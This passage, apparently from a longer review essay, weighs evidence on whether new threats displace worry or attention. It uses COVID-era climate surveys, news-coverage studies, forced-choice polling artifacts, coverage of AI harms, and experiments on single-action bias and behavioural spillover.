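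Something else may therefore have caused the fall, such as fading memories of the 2019 school strikes. However, the questions covered only infection, and people who had lost their jobs or had not seen their families for months might have had pandemic worries that had little to do with catching the virus. Researchers could also ask about money and loneliness.

### Fear of the virus and concern for the climate

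In *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues (2024) analysed two large surveys covering 28 European countries and found that people who feared COVID-19 more also tended to worry more about the climate. Concern about the climate rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, with a slight rise between 2020 and 2021, especially where it had been low.

Stefkovics and colleagues conclude that fear of the virus reinforces climate concern, but a survey of this kind can't support so strong a claim, because people who are generally anxious will tend to fear both. General anxiety doesn't explain the rise in the averages between 2020 and 2021 as easily. That rise took place within the pandemic, though, so it doesn't show what happened when the virus first arrived.

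Austria may be an exception. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the willingness to sacrifice* cites survey data in which Austrians' concern about the environment declined. Unemployment there rose from 8.1% in February 2020 to 12.3% in March, so fear for income, as in 2008, is as plausible a cause as fear of illness.

Ekinci and Van Lange ran experiments to keep differences in people's general anxiety from skewing the results. In May 2021 they randomly assigned 402 UK adults to read either a gloomy article about the pandemic or one about the history of doors. The first group then wrote down what worried them most about the pandemic, and the second wrote down what they would look for when buying a door. The pandemic group reported more anxiety, with an average of 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 36 in the control group.

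Participants decided in advance how much of a £10 bonus they would give to a climate change charity if they won it. If worry about the virus reduces motivation to deal with other threats, the pandemic group should have given less. On average, it gave 5p more, with a 95% confidence interval from 56p less to 65p more. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how willing they were to take environmental action. A second experiment, with 400 other people, found no effect on help for refugees.

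The experiments measured motivation, which could hold steady even if worry about the climate fell. By May 2021 the control group had also lived through more than a year of the pandemic, so the experiment compared worried people with slightly more worried people. Still, an 11-point rise in anxiety is a real change, and motivation should have dropped sharply if the pool worked as its advocates suppose. Among all participants, those who were more anxious after reading gave more to the climate charity, but this result was exploratory and does not show that anxiety caused them to give more.

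Ann Bostrom and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Credible Threat* (2020), based on an American survey experiment. According to Gregersen and colleagues, participants tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on at the time, the virus or climate change. Bostrom and colleagues read this as evidence of a finite pool, but it is better evidence about attention than about worry, because asking people about the pandemic first may bring pandemic policies to mind without making them less worried about the climate.

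Inflation and war in Europe followed the pandemic. Gallup's *Wealthy Nations Don't See Their Own Climate Anxiety* reports that in a 2025 poll, 49% of adults in high-income countries called climate change a very serious threat to their country. That was five points lower than in 2019 and the first time the figure fell below half. Worldwide, though, the share who considered it at least a somewhat serious threat reached a new high of about three in four.

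Gallup did not test for causes. Rising prices are an obvious possible cause in rich countries, but food and fuel also became more expensive in poorer countries, where families spend more of their income on them. Part of the global rise may reflect people forming an opinion for the first time, since the share who gave no answer fell from 18% to 11%. Even so, if new worries generally crowded out existing ones, concern should have fallen in more places than it did.

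### Defending the hypothesis

Evensen and colleagues found little support for the finite pool of worry in their data, but they suggest how the idea could still be right. Climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the 2008 recession, too familiar for a new threat to displace. This would explain why concern about it fell in 2008 but held up in 2020.

This defence can be tested. If it is right, people who had only recently begun to worry about the climate should have lost more of that worry than people who had worried for years, and newer worries of other kinds should have fallen too. The pandemic studies would also understate how easily a new threat could displace worry about deepfakes or extinction, because most people have worried about AI for a much shorter time than about the climate.

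Another defence of the finite pool of worry is that the virus and climate change feel related. Both are global, both involve scientists warning governments, and a person who sees one disaster arrive may take the other more seriously. Worry could then spread from one threat to the other and hide any displacement. Sisco and colleagues tested this and found that the perceived link between the two did not fully explain why worry about them rose together. An earlier poster on the research by Sisco (2020) reports that worry about terrorism also rose with worry about COVID-19. Terrorism has little in common with a virus, so this defence looks weak.

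Coarse survey scales are a poor explanation for average worry that doesn't change. On a five-point scale, a person whose worry slips from 4.3 to 3.8 will probably answer 4 both times, but a large sample can still reveal small changes in the average. Suppose everyone's worry falls by a tenth of a point and people round to the nearest whole number. Most will repeat their earlier answer, but roughly one in ten will answer a full point lower, so the average still falls by about a tenth. Evensen and colleagues detected a change of that size.

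Coarse response scales are a more plausible explanation for the lack of an association in Norway between fear of infection and changes in other worries. That result depends on how much each person's answers changed, and rounding makes individual changes much noisier, so a real association could look weaker than it was. Researchers could test this by asking several questions about each worry, or by using a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing whether the association appears.

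Gregersen and colleagues also suggest that the virus may not have worried Norwegians enough to reduce their worry about climate change. Cases and deaths in Norway were relatively low, and people said they were not very worried about catching the virus themselves. After several waves of infection, they may also have become emotionally numb. Surveys every few weeks would have shown whether climate worry dipped when fear of the virus peaked and recovered afterwards. But unless researchers say beforehand how much worry would be enough, they can use this explanation to excuse any null result.

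They also suggest that the displacement may have run the other way, leaving people who were very worried about the climate with little worry left for the virus. In a January 2021 survey, however, Norwegians who worried more about the climate tended to worry slightly more about the virus too. A general tendency to worry could produce that pattern and hide some displacement, so the survey doesn't settle the question. Researchers could instead check whether people whose climate worry rose shortly before the pandemic feared the virus less than equally anxious people whose climate worry hadn't risen.

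The last defence is that the pool grew, so people in 2020 could worry about the virus without worrying less about the climate. Unlike the others, this defence fits every possible result, because any rise or fall in total worry can be explained as a change in the size of the pool. Testing it would require measuring people's capacity for worry separately from their worry, and saying in advance what makes that capacity grow. In Linville and Fischer's original account, losses use up the resources people need to cope with further losses, so a year of illness, lockdown and lost work should have left most people with less capacity than before.

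## Limited attention in the news, online and in opinion polls

The finite pool of attention is the hypothesis that more attention to one threat means less for others. It is easier to believe than the finite pool of worry, because newspaper space and readers' time are certainly limited, while worry may not be. It also has better evidence. The harder questions are which subjects lose attention when a new one arrives, and whether people who stop reading about a threat also stop worrying about it.

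### Full front pages

Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk set out the best-known version of the theory in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). They treated public attention as a scarce resource that social problems, and the people who promote them, compete for. The media and other arenas of public debate each have a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems they can hold at once. A problem also needs sustained drama to keep its place. A harm could therefore drop out of the news because it has become familiar, even if it is just as serious as before.

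*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) reported that a typical American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes without commercials, which left room for 12 to 15 stories, and that the *New York Times* regularly put seven or eight stories on its front page. An editor who wanted to add a story usually had to drop another.

Cable television was already loosening these limits in 1992, and websites have no page limit. Zhu accepted that new outlets increased the volume of news, but saw little evidence that they increased the number of issues covered. The new outlets also didn't give the audience more time. He also borrowed Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of "surplus compassion", the concern people have left over for distant problems after dealing with those that affect them directly. This is close to a finite pool of worry, but Zhu supported it only with the example that people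 generally care less about international problems when the economy is doing badly.

### Which issues lose

If a news bulletin can't get longer, coverage of something else must shrink when a new issue arrives. To find out what shrinks, Zhu tracked the US budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession for 48 weeks from June 1990. He counted stories about each on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening news, and compared the counts with the share of Americans who named each issue as the country's most important problem.

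For two competing issues, his model of the change in opinion from one week to the next is

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

P is the share of people who named the issue the week before, and Q is the share who named its rival. M is the previous week's coverage of the issue, N is coverage of the rival, and b and c measure how strongly people respond. The first product represents people who start naming the issue, since only people who currently name something else can switch to the deficit in response to news about it. The second represents people who switch to the rival.

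The deficit and the war competed for public attention. War news drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again as the American-led forces prepared to fight. Deficit news drew it back in October, when the federal government shut down. But the recession lost no attention to either issue. More people named the recession when the news covered the war or the deficit more heavily, which Zhu attributed to reporters speculating about the damage to the economy.

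Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six relationships he tested went in the predicted direction, but two of those four were not statistically significant. He also had only 16 polls for the 48 weeks and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between them. The recession result is more interesting because it appeared even though the polls made people choose among issues.

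A new issue might take a little attention from every other issue or a lot from a few. Brosius and Kepplinger (1995), in *Killer and Victim Issues*, compared these possibilities using all the news programmes on Germany's two main television stations in 1986 and 53 weekly surveys about 16 issues. They defined a killer issue as one that pushes several others completely off the agenda and leaves the rest untouched. They found none in the television coverage but some among the public, where coverage of a killer issue raised concern about it and lowered concern about others. A loss of television coverage is therefore a poor guide to which issues lose public concern.

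Environmental problems have often lost attention to other issues. Monika Djerf-Pierre's study of 30 years of television news, *The Crowding-Out Effect* (2012), found that news about the economy and wars crowded them out in times of crisis. However, environmental problems did not crowd out each other. On Sweden's main public news programme between 1961 and 2010, heavy coverage of one type went with more coverage of other types.

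Climate coverage has fallen sharply in recent years, but the causes are less certain. On the three big American broadcast networks, it fell by 35% in 2025, according to a count by the watchdog group Media Matters reported in The Nation (2026). The magazine blames war, immigration crackdowns and other urgent stories, but also notes that almost every newsroom is trying to do more with fewer people. A newsroom that loses its climate reporter may cover the climate less even when there is little other urgent news. In Britain, Richard Thomas compared the BBC's and ITV's ten o'clock bulletins in 2007 and 2014. According to The Conversation, he found much more about the economy in 2014 and almost nothing about the environment, though a comparison of two years can't show that one change caused the other.

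### Attention to the climate during the pandemic

The best evidence that attention and worry can diverge comes from Sisco and colleagues, who measured both as the pandemic spread. They studied Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York from December 2019 to August 2020. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, a poster on the research, lists about 15,000 survey responses from those months, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. A separate survey in April 2020 covered about 5,000 Americans.

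People in the six cities rated how much they worried about, thought about and discussed various threats. The researchers compared these ratings with daily new COVID-19 cases. The table gives results from the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an early version of the published article. Each figure is the change in ratings associated with a one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily new cases, after adjusting for age, income, politics, city and other differences.

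| Threat | Worry | Thought | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.004* |
| Terrorism | +0.001* | −0.02 | −0.01* |

*Not significant at the 5% level.

As cases rose, people thought less about climate change but worried about it more, though both changes were tiny. If the logarithms are natural, a thousandfold rise in daily cases is about 6.9 units, which corresponds to a fall of only about 0.07 points in how much people thought about climate change. An effect this small is statistically significant only because the survey had so many responses. According to the poster, worry about terrorism rose with cases, but in this table the rise is indistinguishable from zero.

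The news and Twitter data support a finite pool of attention more clearly. In weeks when the virus got more coverage, the news contained less about climate change and terrorism and more about the economy and unemployment. The gain for the economy was roughly twice the combined losses for climate change and terrorism. If news organisations published about as much as usual, most of the space for the virus and its economic effects must have come from subjects the researchers didn't count. Like the recession in Zhu's study, the economy gained attention from its connection to the bigger story.

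In the American survey, people who rated their worry about the virus one point higher rated their worry about climate change about half a point higher, after adjusting for party and ideology. The difference was 0.17 points for the economy and close to zero for illegal immigration. If some people had just given high ratings to everything, their worry about illegal immigration should have been higher too. The longitudinal data help to rule out general anxiety as the explanation, because people tended to worry more about the climate when their own worry about the virus increased.

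Attention to climate change fell much further in Switzerland. *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change* (2021) analysed about 1.06 million items from 34 Swiss news outlets, published between April 2019 and October 2020. A statistical model based on data up to the end of January 2020 predicted how much climate coverage there would have been without the virus. Actual coverage was 46% lower, or about 60 fewer articles a day. Swiss Twitter users posted 55% fewer climate tweets than the model predicted.

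These estimates may be too high because the model was fitted to data from an unusual period. From spring 2019 to January 2020, school strikes, a Swiss election and Greta Thunberg's visits kept the climate in the news, and some of that interest might have faded anyway. About 174,000 of the articles mentioned the virus. If nearly all of them appeared after January 2020 and the outlets published at a steady rate, they made up about a third of the output in those months. By this rough calculation, coverage of each other subject would have fallen by about a third if the virus had displaced them all proportionally. The climate seems to have lost more coverage than most.

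Facebook users also shared less about the climate early in the pandemic. Spisak and colleagues found that climate links made up a median of 0.25% of all the links Americans shared each day before late March 2020, and 0.05% from then until early August. The number of climate links fell too, so the smaller percentage was not just a result of people sharing so much about the virus. Attention can return within months if an event attracts it. Sharing picked up again in the autumn, when record wildfires burned in the West, and the rebound was largest there.

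### Why calmer tweets do not show less worry

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh argued in 2022 that Twitter showed a finite pool of worry as well as attention. Smirnov counted 8 million tweets mentioning climate change in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to TBR News Media's *D. None of the Above*. The count fell by about a third in two years, even though more people were using Twitter and the traditional media covered the climate more in 2021. Days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths had fewer climate tweets, and those tweets were less negative, with less fear and anger.

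The fall in the number of tweets about the climate is good evidence that people were paying less attention to it, because a person who tweets about the climate chooses it over everything else she could be doing or writing about at that moment. In April 2020 many people had something more urgent to discuss, whether or not they had become less worried about the climate.

The change in tone seems closer to a measure of worry, but it could come from a change in who was tweeting. Suppose that worried individuals post 600 climate tweets a day, half of them fearful, and organisations post 400, a tenth of them fearful. In total, 34% of the tweets are fearful. When a pandemic begins, the individuals are busy with the virus and post half as often, while the organisations post as much as before. The fearful share falls to 190 of 700 tweets, or about 27%, although nobody has become less worried about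 the climate.

A follow-up study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), used three standard lists of emotional words to measure emotion in nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It adjusted for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 presidential election. Expressions of fear and anxiety about the climate again fell when the virus surged, most strongly in 2020 and less in each of the next two years. The adjustments make it less likely that a lull in climate news caused the pattern, but they don't rule out a change in who was tweeting. Tracking the same users over time would be a better check on that. The study notes that surveys favour a finite pool of attention over a finite pool of worry. Evensen and colleagues also saw attention on Twitter wane without a matching change in what Britons told them about the climate.

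### Questions that force a choice

Opinion polls can make one worry seem to displace another when it hasn't. When a poll asks for the single most important problem, the answers have to add up to 100%. Suppose 20% of people name lost jobs, 16% name deepfakes and the rest name other things. After a wave of redundancies, 40% name lost jobs, so the combined share for all other answers falls from 80% to 60%. If those answers all shrink in proportion, deepfakes fall to 12%, and a newspaper could report that concern about deepfakes has dropped by a quarter, even though everyone may be as worried about them as before, or more so.

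Ranking has the same effect on correlations. Suppose each person ranks five AI harms from 1 to 5. The ranks always add up to 15, so the total has no variance. The variance of a total is the sum of the items' variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs. Five items make ten pairs, so if every item has the same variance v, and r is the average correlation between items, then

5v + 20rv = 0, so r = −0.25

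When people rank k harms, the average correlation between the ranks is −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two harms and about −0.11 for ten. It is negative even if people who worry more about one harm also worry more about all the others. An average of −0.25 among five ranked harms therefore gives no information about how people worry.

Some polls let people name two problems, or as many as they like. Zhu cites studies in which people who could name any number of issues still named no more than four or five on average. This limit may reflect what people can recall or can be bothered to list, rather than what worries them.

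Forced choices can complicate even a sophisticated analysis, as in Marasco (2023), *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*. Regular surveys in 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 asked people for the two most important issues they personally faced. Marasco converted the answers into shares of a total and fitted a model that biologists use for species that compete or prey on each other. In the results, concern about the economy lowered concern about the environment 60.6% of the time, while concern about the environment raised concern about the economy 61.7% of the time. Marasco therefore suggested a "pyramid of worries" with the economy at the bottom and the environment at the top.

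Part of the problem is that the model uses shares of a total, so when one category becomes more attractive, the shares of the others must fall. Also, except in borderline cases, whether the model shows other worries reducing concern about the environment depends on a single coefficient, the environment's own. It gives the same figure, 60.6%, for the effect of other worries in general on the environment as for the effect of the economy. The method therefore can't show that the economy in particular reduced concern about the environment. Many Europeans may set the environment aside when money is short, but asking them how worried they are about each issue separately would give better evidence.

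Rankings make worries seem to compete, because moving one up forces another down. Separate ratings have the opposite bias. They make worries seem to rise together, because some people give high numbers to everything. Suppose a person's rating of a harm is the sum of her general tendency to rate high or low and her feelings about that particular harm. If these vary equally across people, and feelings about different harms are unrelated, the ratings will still correlate at 0.5.

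Researchers can ask the same people to both rank AI harms and rate their worry about each one, then repeat the questions later. If deepfakes fall only in the ranking, as they did for Marta, people's priorities have changed without their worrying less about deepfakes. If their ratings of deepfakes fall too, there is a serious possibility that other worries have displaced that one.

### How the news divides its attention among AI harms

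News about AI risk has grown at the expense of other subjects. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that AI risk was the subject of a small share of *Wall Street Journal* articles before 2016 but has been a prominent and persistent topic since. Critics of talk about extinction complain that it takes up attention that should go to jobs, deepfakes and bias.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined a worldwide sample of AI news and found that catastrophe did not dominate the coverage. The table shows the share of articles that covered each type of risk.

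| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | 14.2% |
| Content safety | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Seven articles covered societal risks for every one about existential risk. The sample predates the dispute of September 2026, so the proportions may have changed. The categories are also too broad to give separate figures for jobs, deepfakes and bias.

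The shares add up to about 115%, so some articles must have covered more than one type of risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly identified 36,793 harmful impacts in 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, or about three per article. A front page may have room for only one AI story, but that story can cover fraud, redundancies and an executive's fear of extinction. Researchers who assign each article to a single harm would miss this overlap and create artificial competition between harms, as pollsters do when they accept only one answer.

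Articles that mix topics are also hard to classify. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of three newspapers in which comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons or climate impacts were a common theme. An article about regulating chatbots may mention nuclear weapons in only one sentence. If a researcher's rules count that article as coverage of catastrophe, the results could make catastrophe look much more prominent than it is to readers.

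In one more recent count, *Perceptions of AI* (2026), the media-monitoring company CARMA analysed 6,006 articles that 500 outlets published between January and June 2026, with a closer look at military uses, a backlash among young people and the role of chief executives. A single count can't show whether one harm has drawn attention away from another. To find that out, researchers would have to count the same harms in the same outlets over several years.

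Testing whether coverage of one AI harm displaces coverage of others requires the number of articles as well as the shares. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI harms one year and 300 the next. Articles that deal mainly with catastrophe rise from 7 to 45, and their share from 7% to 15%. The share left for all the other harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs, falls from 93% to 85%, even though the number of articles about them rises from 93 to 255. The shares alone would suggest displacement, but if the newspaper cut anything to publish more about catastrophe, it cut articles on subjects other than AI harms.

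The history of other issues gives reasons to expect either result. Coverage of one AI harm may increase coverage of others, as happened with environmental problems in Sweden, since a newspaper that hires an AI correspondent to report on extinction will probably also get articles about chatbots and fraud. But an editor who wants only one AI story for a bulletin has to choose between harms. The Swiss method could help separate these effects. Researchers could use coverage up to August 2026 to predict how many articles about deepfakes, bias and lost jobs would have appeared that autumn without the September warnings, then compare the prediction with what newspapers published. A shortfall would suggest displacement, provided no other big story took the space.

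## Single-action bias: whether one response ends the search for others

Single-action bias is the tendency to take one step against a threat and then stop, even though further steps would help. The person's own response makes the worry go away, whereas in the finite pool of worry a new threat takes worry away from an old one. Single-action bias can therefore occur with only one threat. It would matter for AI harms if, for example, a parent made her child's photos private and then stopped looking for other protection against deepfakes.

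### Farmers in Illinois

Elke Weber, who brought the finite pool of worry to a wider audience, also named single-action bias. Roston (2022), in *Climate change measures are a lot more popular than Americans think*, traces the idea to her first faculty job, at the University of Illinois in the late 1980s. She and agricultural economists surveyed local farmers there about climate change. Some wanted the government to deal with it, some said they would change how they grew their crops, and some saw ways to protect themselves financially. According to Roston, none considered that climate change might call for several responses over a long period.

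*Perception and expectation of climate change* (Weber, 1998) describes 48 farmers in the east-central part of the state, about half of whom did not believe in global warming. Weber later wrote that farmers who were concerned about warming might irrigate, secure their crop prices on the futures market or lobby for government measures such as ethanol taxes, but hardly ever did more than one of these. This pattern is probably based on only the two dozen or so farmers who believed in warming.

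Weber's later account gives no percentages, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on them. Suppose choosing one of the three responses has no effect on choosing the others. If a third of farmers choose each response, 26% should choose two or more, so finding hardly any such farmers would be good evidence that one response discourages others. But if only a tenth choose each response, fewer than 3% should choose two or more, so "hardly ever" would be expected even without a bias.

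The two accounts of the surveys also differ. Weber describes what the farmers did, while Roston describes what they said they preferred or would do. Roston adds that finding one technique they liked seemed to make them overlook the others. A farmer who has only thought of irrigating is no safer than before, so he has little reason to feel relieved and may just have run out of ideas.

Weber compares the farmers to radiologists, who often stop searching an X-ray after finding one lesion and so miss others. The comparison shows how a first success could end a search, but it doesn't support her explanation, which depends on worry. Radiologists search because it is their job, whether or not the patient worries them. People who miss a second target may also still be searching. In *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* (2013), the psychologists Stephen Adamo, Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff found that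 people who kept searching were more likely to miss a second target if they looked at it a fraction of a second after finding the first, while the first still had their attention.

### How relief could end the search

In Weber's explanation, people act on a threat because worrying about it is unpleasant. Once they have acted, their worry subsides and they lose their motive to do more, even if most of the danger remains. Weber compares the worry to a flag that goes up when danger is near and comes down after any protective action. That action may not be the most effective one, and it can differ from person to person. She suggests that this response served our ancestors well because a single action was generally enough against the dangers they faced.

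If this explanation is right, worry should fall after the first step, and the people whose worry falls most should be the least likely to take a second. A step that calms people without protecting them should end the search for other responses just as effectively as one that does protect them. Reviving the worry should restart the search.

A first step may not always calm people. A man who installs a burglar alarm and sets it every night may think about burglars more than he did before.

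Hansen and colleagues, including Weber, looked for the bias in the planting exercise they gave 14 Argentine farmers. The farmers rated from 0 to 10 how much attention they would give to four types of action: dividing the land among crops, adjusting how they planted maize, pricing their crops, and other farm management. If one action replaced others, farmers who planned to give more attention to one should have planned to give less to the rest, especially after the forecast of a dry spring. The researchers found no significant sign of this. The forecast raised planned attention to pricing from 7.8 to 8.4 and hardly changed the other three ratings.

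Hansen and colleagues offered a reasonable defence of the bias. The farmers had rated all four actions together without carrying out any of them, so nothing had relieved their worry. The researchers therefore looked at what farmers did on their own farms. Those who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) and less likely to have ever bought crop insurance (−0.47). The first correlation was significant at the 1% level. A correlation of that size needs at least 24 people to reach that level, so more farmers must have answered these questions than took part in the exercise.

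These correlations could have other causes. A farmer who has paid for a grain store may have no money left for pumps, or may need less insurance because he can wait for a better price. Hansen and colleagues also found that people who had farmed longer were less likely to buy insurance. If long-established farms are more likely to have grain stores, that alone could explain why farmers with storage were less likely to be insured. When Weber presented the evidence for single-action bias in 2006, she cited both correlations but left out the exercise that had found no bias.

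### Other reasons to stop after one step

Suppose Marta is afraid that someone will make deepfakes of her teenage daughter. She sets the girl's social media accounts to private and does nothing else. She may have stopped because her worry went away, but people also stop for other reasons.

One is **moral licensing**, in which people use a good deed to excuse a later lapse. To test for it, researchers could ask Marta to donate to a charity for victims of deepfakes instead of changing the privacy settings. The donation makes her daughter no safer, so it should do little to relieve Marta's worry, but it may make her feel that she has done her share. If she then takes no steps to protect her daughter and also refuses a neighbour's request for a favour, moral licensing is the better explanation, because single-action bias would not explain the refusal. *More green than gray* (Geiger, Brick and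 colleagues, 2021) notes that several studies have questioned whether moral licensing replicates, so the effect may itself be weak or rare.

**Risk compensation** means taking more risks because one feels protected, as when a cyclist rides faster after putting on a helmet. If Marta starts posting more photos of her daughter once the accounts are private, she is compensating. Single-action bias predicts only that she will not add further protection. A second way to tell the two apart is to have somebody else provide the protection. If the social media company makes all children's accounts private and Marta responds by posting more photos, she is compensating even though she took no protective step herself.

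Marta may also have judged, correctly, that one measure was enough. She put the chance of a deepfake this year at 2%. Suppose a second measure, writing to schools and sports clubs about old photos, would take a weekend and halve whatever risk remained. If the privacy settings have already cut the risk to 0.1%, the weekend's work would prevent a deepfake in one case out of 2,000, and she could sensibly skip it. If they have cut the risk only to 1.8%, it would prevent one in about 110. Researchers can test this explanation by telling some people that the first measure works well and others that it barely works. The second group will do more than the first if people are judging the remaining danger, and about the same if they are not.

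People can also reason sensibly from wrong information when they decide that one measure is enough. Someone who believes that privacy settings stop nearly all deepfakes will see no need for a second measure, even if she is as worried as ever about the few that get through. She needs better information about privacy settings, and frightening her again might not help.

### Saving electricity in Japan

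Much of the research that might bear on single-action bias is about spillover, the effect of one action on others, which can be positive or negative. Truelove, Carrico and colleagues (2014), in a review that Weber co-wrote, define it as the effect of an intervention on later behaviours that it does not directly target. This definition is broader than single-action bias. A campaign to save energy might lower support for a tax because people saved energy, or because its message persuaded them that households could solve the problem. The second would be negative spillover even if nobody had saved any energy.

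The best-known example of negative spillover comes from Japan, which began a national campaign to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. About four years later, Seth Werfel, a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people there. Half checked off the energy-saving actions they had taken during the campaign. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, the others either read a description of the campaign without a checklist or received no information about it. Everyone then said whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

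Stanford University's *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (2017) reports that people who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax. Those who had performed the listed actions also tended to say that individual efforts mattered more than the government's, and that saving energy and protecting the environment should not be a top national priority. When Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time, opposition to government action grew most among those who ticked the most boxes. His article, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), covers more than 14,000 participants in all.

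Werfel chose at random who received the checklist, so the checklist very probably caused the drop in support. But it changed only what people were thinking about. Both groups had lived through the same campaign and had presumably saved similar amounts of electricity. If saving electricity had relieved their worry, it would have done so years earlier and in both groups, so that relief can't explain why the groups differed.

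Werfel's explanation is that the checklist made people feel they had done enough. When he tested whether feeling morally good about themselves made people oppose government action, the results were inconclusive. People who ticked a box to say they thought recycling was important were also 15% less likely to support the tax. Neither relief nor pride in past efforts explains this very well, because an opinion is not a past effort and reduces no danger. By contrast, a checklist with a single very easy action had no significant effect.

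Newer studies have found similar effects. Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, studied owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that some of the 1,846 respondents first read about how important it was for individuals to save energy and reduce waste. Reading this lowered their support for climate policy in farming, but was less likely to lower support for biodiversity policies. The questionnaire also asked how worried people were about climate change, but respondents had only read about saving energy and had taken no step that could have relieved their worry.

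Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) describes an American study of how to teach people which personal choices affect emissions most. Teaching that focused only on personal behaviour could make people less willing to vote or protest for the climate. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, advises campaigners to present such behaviours as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. This is sensible if people overestimate their progress, but it may help less if they have stopped acting because they no longer feel worried.

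### Cheap policies and expensive ones

Governments can also use a nudge, a policy that steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives, to discourage them from burning fossil fuels. In six experiments published in 2019, three behavioural scientists tested whether a nudge would reduce support for a carbon tax. The nudge was a rule requiring electricity companies to enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined they were policymakers and decided which policies to introduce.

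In one experiment with about 800 people, 45% supported the tax when it was the only policy on offer, compared with 26% when they could also choose the green energy nudge. When the nudge was instead about saving for retirement, support for the tax was 44%. People therefore seem to have treated the green energy nudge as a substitute for the tax, rather than just being reluctant to introduce two policies at once.

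The researchers also varied the order of the decisions. Support for the tax was 61% among people who decided on it first and 43% among those who decided on the nudge first. But people who had already decided on the tax supported the nudge as much as anyone else. This asymmetry counts against single-action bias, which should appear whichever action comes first. It is easier to explain if people were looking for a way to avoid the cost of the tax, which only the nudge offers.

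In the last experiment, 60% supported the tax after considering the nudge. Support was 72% among people who also learned that the nudge would do little to reduce emissions, and 73% among those who learned that the government could use the carbon tax revenue to lower other taxes. Participants in the first experiment had rated the nudge about as effective as the tax. Many people therefore seem to have decided reasonably, given a convenient but mistaken belief about how well the nudge would work. Learning that it would do little might also have raised support by reviving their worry, but imagining that they were introducing a policy is unlikely to have relieved much worry.

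Roston suggests that whole populations can have single-action bias, and that Americans might assume climate policy is complete now that Congress has passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the large climate law of 2022. The nudge experiments suggest a simpler explanation for any such complacency, which is that few voters know how much a law will achieve, and those who would rather not pay for another one have a reason to overestimate its effects. The same explanation could apply to laws against a single AI harm.

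A related fear is that people who learn about ways to adapt to a warmer climate, such as sea walls, will care less about cutting emissions. This would be closer to risk compensation than to single-action bias. Amanda Carrico and colleagues found little evidence of it in *Does Learning About Climate Change Adaptation Change Support for Mitigation?* (2015). People who have already protected their homes would provide a better test, because learning about sea walls is less reassuring than living behind one.

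### When personal action does no harm

Weber herself helped show that negative spillover on policy support is less common than the Japanese result might suggest. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only when people read that individuals, not industry, would pay for the policy, and even then only after certain kinds of reflection. If relief from worry were causing the drop, it should hardly matter who pays, because a person who has stopped worrying has no more reason to support a tax on industry than a tax on herself.

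The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* summarises three surveys from 2021 and 2022, covering nearly 6,000 American adults in total. Reminding people of climate actions they had already taken made them more likely to feel they had done enough, and made them see themselves more as environmentalists. They were no less willing to take collective action. Their support for a carbon tax on companies rose, while their support for one on individuals did not change. The feeling of having done enough, which Werfel considered the cause of the drop in Japan, can therefore grow without lowering support. The stronger environmental identity may have offset its effect.

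In all these experiments, people thought about, read about or imagined actions. Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, came closer to the situation that single-action bias describes. The study randomly assigned 125 people to two groups and invited one group to adopt a new environmental behaviour of their choice for three weeks. Those who adopted one became more likely to contact their senator about climate change. The new behaviour had little direct effect on their other environmental habits or their support for policies to reduce emissions. Some participants felt more responsible for the environment afterwards, which indirectly increased their support for such policies.

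The study was small and could easily have missed a slight tendency to stop after one step. With 125 people in two equal groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, but they will often miss smaller ones. Even so, the increase in contact with senators is the opposite of what the bias predicts.

Two meta-analyses give a better estimate of the average by combining the results of many studies. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) drew on 22 studies. Geiger and colleagues later combined 38, with 26,613 participants, but left out policy support as an outcome. The table gives the average spillover in standard deviations, where a negative number means that a first action made a second less likely.

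| Effect on | Maki and colleagues | Geiger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to take another action | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Taking another action | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Support for policies | −0.01 | Not included |

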